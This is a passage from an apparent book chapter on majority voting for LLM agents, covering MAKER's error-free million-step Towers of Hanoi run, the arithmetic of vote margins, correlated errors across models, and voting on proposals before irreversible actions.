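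Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency for language models in 2022. The model reasons through a question several times, with some randomness, and the most common final answer is used. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Further samples added little, presumably because the model's most common answer to most of the remaining questions was wrong, which more votes can't correct.

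### How MAKER completed a million steps

Self-consistency votes only on the final answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues describe MAKER, a system that votes on every step. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models had rarely solved the puzzle with more than five or six disks.

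MAKER has three parts:

1. **Minimal steps.** Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no other history. The model returns its move and the new position, which goes into the next prompt.
2. **Voting.** The harness collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.
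3. **Red-flagging.** The harness discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format and asks again, instead of trying to repair it.

Red-flagging works because a model tends to produce longer responses when its reasoning has gone wrong. The error rate was around 0.1% for short responses but about 10% for those longer than roughly 700 tokens.

The researchers first estimated each model's error rate on a sample of steps, then calculated which model would be the cheapest way to get a 95% chance of solving the puzzle. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and set k to 3. Choosing this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

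The run still took over 3.1 million responses, at three or more per step. The shortest response in the first round had 256 tokens, so the run produced at least about 800 million tokens. Nearly all of this output came from the first three rounds of voting, because few steps needed more.

### The arithmetic of the vote

Suppose each sample gives one of two answers, the right one with probability p or the wrong one with probability 1 − p. The vote is then a version of gambler's ruin, in which the gambler starts with k dollars, bets $1 a round and stops at zero or 2k dollars.

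Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with m votes for the wrong answer and m + k for the right one. Its probability is p^(m+k) × (1 − p)^m. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^m × (1 − p)^(m+k). The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever m is. Those are therefore the odds that the right answer wins the vote, which gives:

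error per step = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

In the standard case, p / (1 − p) is 99. If k is 2, the error rate falls from 1% to 1 / (1 + 99²), or about one in 9,800. The first two samples usually agree, so a step needs 2.04 samples on average.

| Lead required (k) | Samples per step | Error-free runs, 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
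| 2 | 2.04 | 99% | 36% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 99.99% | 99% | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | practically 100% | 99.99% | 99% |

Raising k by one allows a run about 99 times as long at the same success rate. The lead needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a success rate t over n steps, it is approximately:

k ≈ ln(n / ln(1/t)) / ln(p / (1 − p)), rounded up

To succeed in 95% of runs, the agent in the standard case needs a lead of 2 votes for 100 steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion. If it made errors on 10% of steps, it would need a lead of 4 votes for 100 steps and 8 for a million.

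Voting on long stretches of work costs far more than voting on each step, because two samples of many steps rarely match. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost is proportional to 1 / p^(m − 1), where p is the chance of getting a single step right and m is the number of steps in each sample. With a 1% error rate per step, sampling 100 steps at a time costs about 2.7 times as much as voting on each step, and sampling 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much.

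### Errors that every sample shares

The formula assumes that each sample is an independent draw with the same chance of being right at every step. Suppose the model always gives the same wrong answer on 0.2% of steps. Voting cannot correct those steps, so at most about 82% of 100-step runs (0.998^100) can succeed, however large k is.

Voting can also raise a step's error rate. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer 60%, voting until one answer leads by 3 picks the wrong answer 77% of the time.

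Before the main Hanoi run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This was weak evidence that errors were independent, because by the rule of three, up to 0.03% of steps, or about 300 in the full puzzle, could still have had repeated errors. In the full run, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than independence predicts, especially when the harness repaired badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers instead removed some of the shared errors.

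One step needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and made the same illegal move each time. It recorded the new position in two different ways, so the harness split the wrong votes between two answers. If the harness had compared only the moves, it would have counted those votes together.

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that each version was extremely reliable, but that more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. This result doesn't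 show that extra versions are useless, because the experiment tested only whether versions fail independently, as Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failure rates are extremely low, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent. At those rates, joint failures are too rare to measure, like agent B's losses.

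### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models instead of one does not fully avoid shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

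More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because accurate models would agree on a right answer that the test marks as wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right 75% of the time, would have scored about 98%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but as with pass@k, that helps only if someone can tell which model is right.

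The reliability of a vote depends on how often the models are wrong on the same question and how often their wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in one measure. Of all pairs of samples in which at least one model is wrong, it is the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

Agreement isn't a reliable sign of correctness either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at questions where GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer. Each model's own samples mostly agreed on that answer too, though the comparison covered only 46 questions.

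### When the most common answer is wrong

The right answer will win a large enough vote if it is the most common answer, even if it doesn't have a majority. For example, it will win if it comes up 30% of the time and seven wrong answers come up 10% of the time each.

Majority voting often lowers accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. Choosing the best number of samples for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points over a single sample, but none of the three signals tested could predict which questions would benefit from more samples.

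The harness must also recognize when two answers are the same. This is easy for a payment, where it can compare the amount and the account number, but harder for a message to a customer. Suppose 60% of samples propose the right reply in three wordings, 20% each, and 40% propose a wrong reply in identical words. A vote that counts only exact matches would pick the wrong reply.

### A puzzle with a few hard steps

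In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested MAKER-style voting on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces must swap places. They gave the model the best strategy, asked for one move at a time and required a lead of three votes, but didn't use red-flagging.

On the Towers of Hanoi, errors were spread fairly evenly over the steps, which suits voting. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. When it was wrong, it had usually chosen the right move but miscopied a long row of identical pieces, leaving one out or adding one.

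The table gives the share of puzzles solved. LEAD is the paper's own method.

| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | One sample per move | Vote with a lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
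| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting helped a lot in some rows, but less than the formula predicts. In the first row, a 14% success rate over 143 moves means an average error rate of about 1.4% per move. If every move had that error rate and samples were independent, voting with a lead of 3 would solve almost every puzzle, but it solved only 76%.

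GPT-5.2's results also show that length wasn't the main obstacle. With voting, it solved nearly every puzzle with 14 or 16 pieces per side but none with 15, because at least one move in that version was too hard.

LEAD is designed to get past such moves by changing where the model starts. When the samples for a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the harness votes on the resulting predictions for the current move. On its hardest move in the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right in 50% of samples when it started at that move and in all samples when it started two moves earlier.

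With o4-mini and 12 pieces, the method used about 4.4 times as many tokens as plain voting. It can also fail when the first samples all agree on a wrong answer, because it then never looks ahead. To avoid this with GPT-5.2 and 17 pieces, the researchers had to raise the number of first samples to 70. Looking ahead is easier in a puzzle with fixed rules than in a conversation, where the next state depends on what a customer says.

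The hard moves mostly differed between models, so a vote among several models might have helped here. Pushkin and Abbé suggested this but didn't test it.

### Why did Sinha and colleagues find so little benefit?

Sinha and colleagues also tried voting in their running-sum task, where a model looks up numbers and keeps a total. They sampled several answers from Gemma3 12B at each turn and took the most common one. They compared this with step-by-step reasoning, using about the same total number of tokens for each. Voting improved the results only slightly, far less than reasoning did.

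One likely reason is that all the samples at a turn shared the same conversation, including the model's earlier mistakes. If self-conditioning pushes the model towards another error, it affects every sample. MAKER gives each call only the current position, which has already won a vote. A shorter context also helped in the running-sum task.

The models also gave their sampled answers without reasoning first. When a turn required two additions, models that answered directly almost always failed, so the right answer had little chance of winning a vote. In MAKER, even the small model wrote out its reasoning before each move.

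The results are compatible because Sinha and colleagues compared voting with reasoning, while MAKER combined them on steps the model already got right about 999 times in 1,000. Nobody has varied the history, the reasoning and the voting separately on the same task, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### Tasks without a list of steps

MAKER received the strategy for the puzzle in advance, and every step had the same form, whereas a customer-service agent has to work out its next step as it goes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes someone can divide the task into steps the model usually gets right.

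In a preliminary experiment, models divided the task themselves and voted on how to do it. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and reached 95% on six-digit ones, though multiplication has a clear structure.

Making steps smaller can increase errors. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, divided a sales-tax task among agents in five ways. The two coarsest divisions led to 49 and 56 wrong runs, the two in the middle to 34 each, and the finest to 46. With the finest division, 39 of the 46 errors first appeared in the last step, where one agent combined the others' results.

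### Agents on websites and phones

Studies of more realistic agents have found much smaller gains from voting. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a web agent propose several actions at each step and carry out the most common one. They tested it with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the WebArena-Lite and Online-Mind2Web benchmarks.

| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite, tasks completed | Online-Mind2Web, tasks completed |
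|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Sampling 20 proposals per step used about 20 times as many tokens as sampling one. The fall on Online-Mind2Web comes from a single run of 300 tasks, but it is probably too large to be due to chance alone. Lee and colleagues think votes were split among actions that meant the same thing. They used another model call to group equivalent answers, such as "N/A" and "Not found", but it may have missed some.

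Disagreement among the proposals was higher in runs that failed, so the researchers used it to decide when to call an arbiter, a further model call that chooses among the options. With the best settings, this raised success to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web, using about as many tokens as five proposals per step. Calling the arbiter at every step worked less well, partly because it sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote that was right.

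Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, found a similar pattern in agents that tap and type on screens. For one small model, a vote among nine proposals raised the share of correct steps only from 60.7% to 61.5%. If the proposals had been independent, each with a 60.7% chance of being right at every step, the vote would have been right on about 75% of steps.

The right action was often among the proposals without being the most common. Bel therefore draws each proposed tap on a copy of the screenshot and has a separate model judge how likely that tap is to be right. This raised the share of correct steps to 65.4% and also improved task success in live tests with two other models. Unlike a vote, a judge can pick a right answer that only one sample proposed, but its own errors can then lead to wrong actions too.

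### Voting before the action

Proposing an action changes nothing outside the model, so a harness can collect ten proposals for a refund and issue only one, whereas completing the run ten times would issue ten refunds.

Benchmarks can hide this difference. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) scores majority voting on τ²-bench by running an agent several times and checking whether most of the runs passed. This is possible in a test because the grader has the correct result and extra runs do no harm.

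Voting on whole runs may not help much even when it is safe. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action often led to the same wrong answer. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left roughly 40% of questions unanswered.

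A harness could apply the same rule to proposals for irreversible actions. Suppose that, in the standard case, it collects three proposals at each of the five irreversible steps and calls a person unless all three agree. If errors are independent, almost no wrong action is carried out, and about 14% of runs need a person at least once. If the model is reliably wrong on 0.2% of those steps, about 1% of runs still contain an irreversible error, compared with 4.9% without the rule.

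Proposals also share the agent's earlier errors. In the example where each payment depends on ten lookups, voting only on the payment would lower the share of runs with an irreversible error from 9.5% to about 5%. Voting would miss the rest because every proposal would use the same wrong account number. To catch those errors, each sample would have to repeat the lookups too, which is safe because lookups only read information.
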